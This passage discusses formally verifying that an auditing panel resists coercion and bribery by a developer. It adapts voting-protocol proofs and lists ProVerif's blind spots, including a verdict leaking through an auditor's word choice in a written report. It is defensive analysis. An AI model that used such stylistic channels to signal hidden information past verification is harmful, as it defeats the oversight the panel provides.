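Verdict-coercion-resistance is harder to check because it covers every set of orders the developer might give. For the fake-credential design, the analyst could start from Backes and colleagues' proof, which treats the talliers as one trusted authority. In their definition, a second voter abstains when the coerced one votes, so the analyst would have to replace that assumption for a panel where every auditor must deliver a verdict.

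A successful proof would also leave out much of what matters in bribery. Like the definitions it tests, ProVerif doesn't model how likely events are, so a design that relies on dummy entries would pass even if the talliers almost never added them. It also doesn't model payments that depend on the panel's result.

ProVerif also would not detect a leak through Ada's writing style. It represents a written report as a symbol, with only the equations the analyst supplies. If an adjective in the report revealed the verdict, ProVerif would still classify the verdict as secret unless the analyst had included an equation for that leak.
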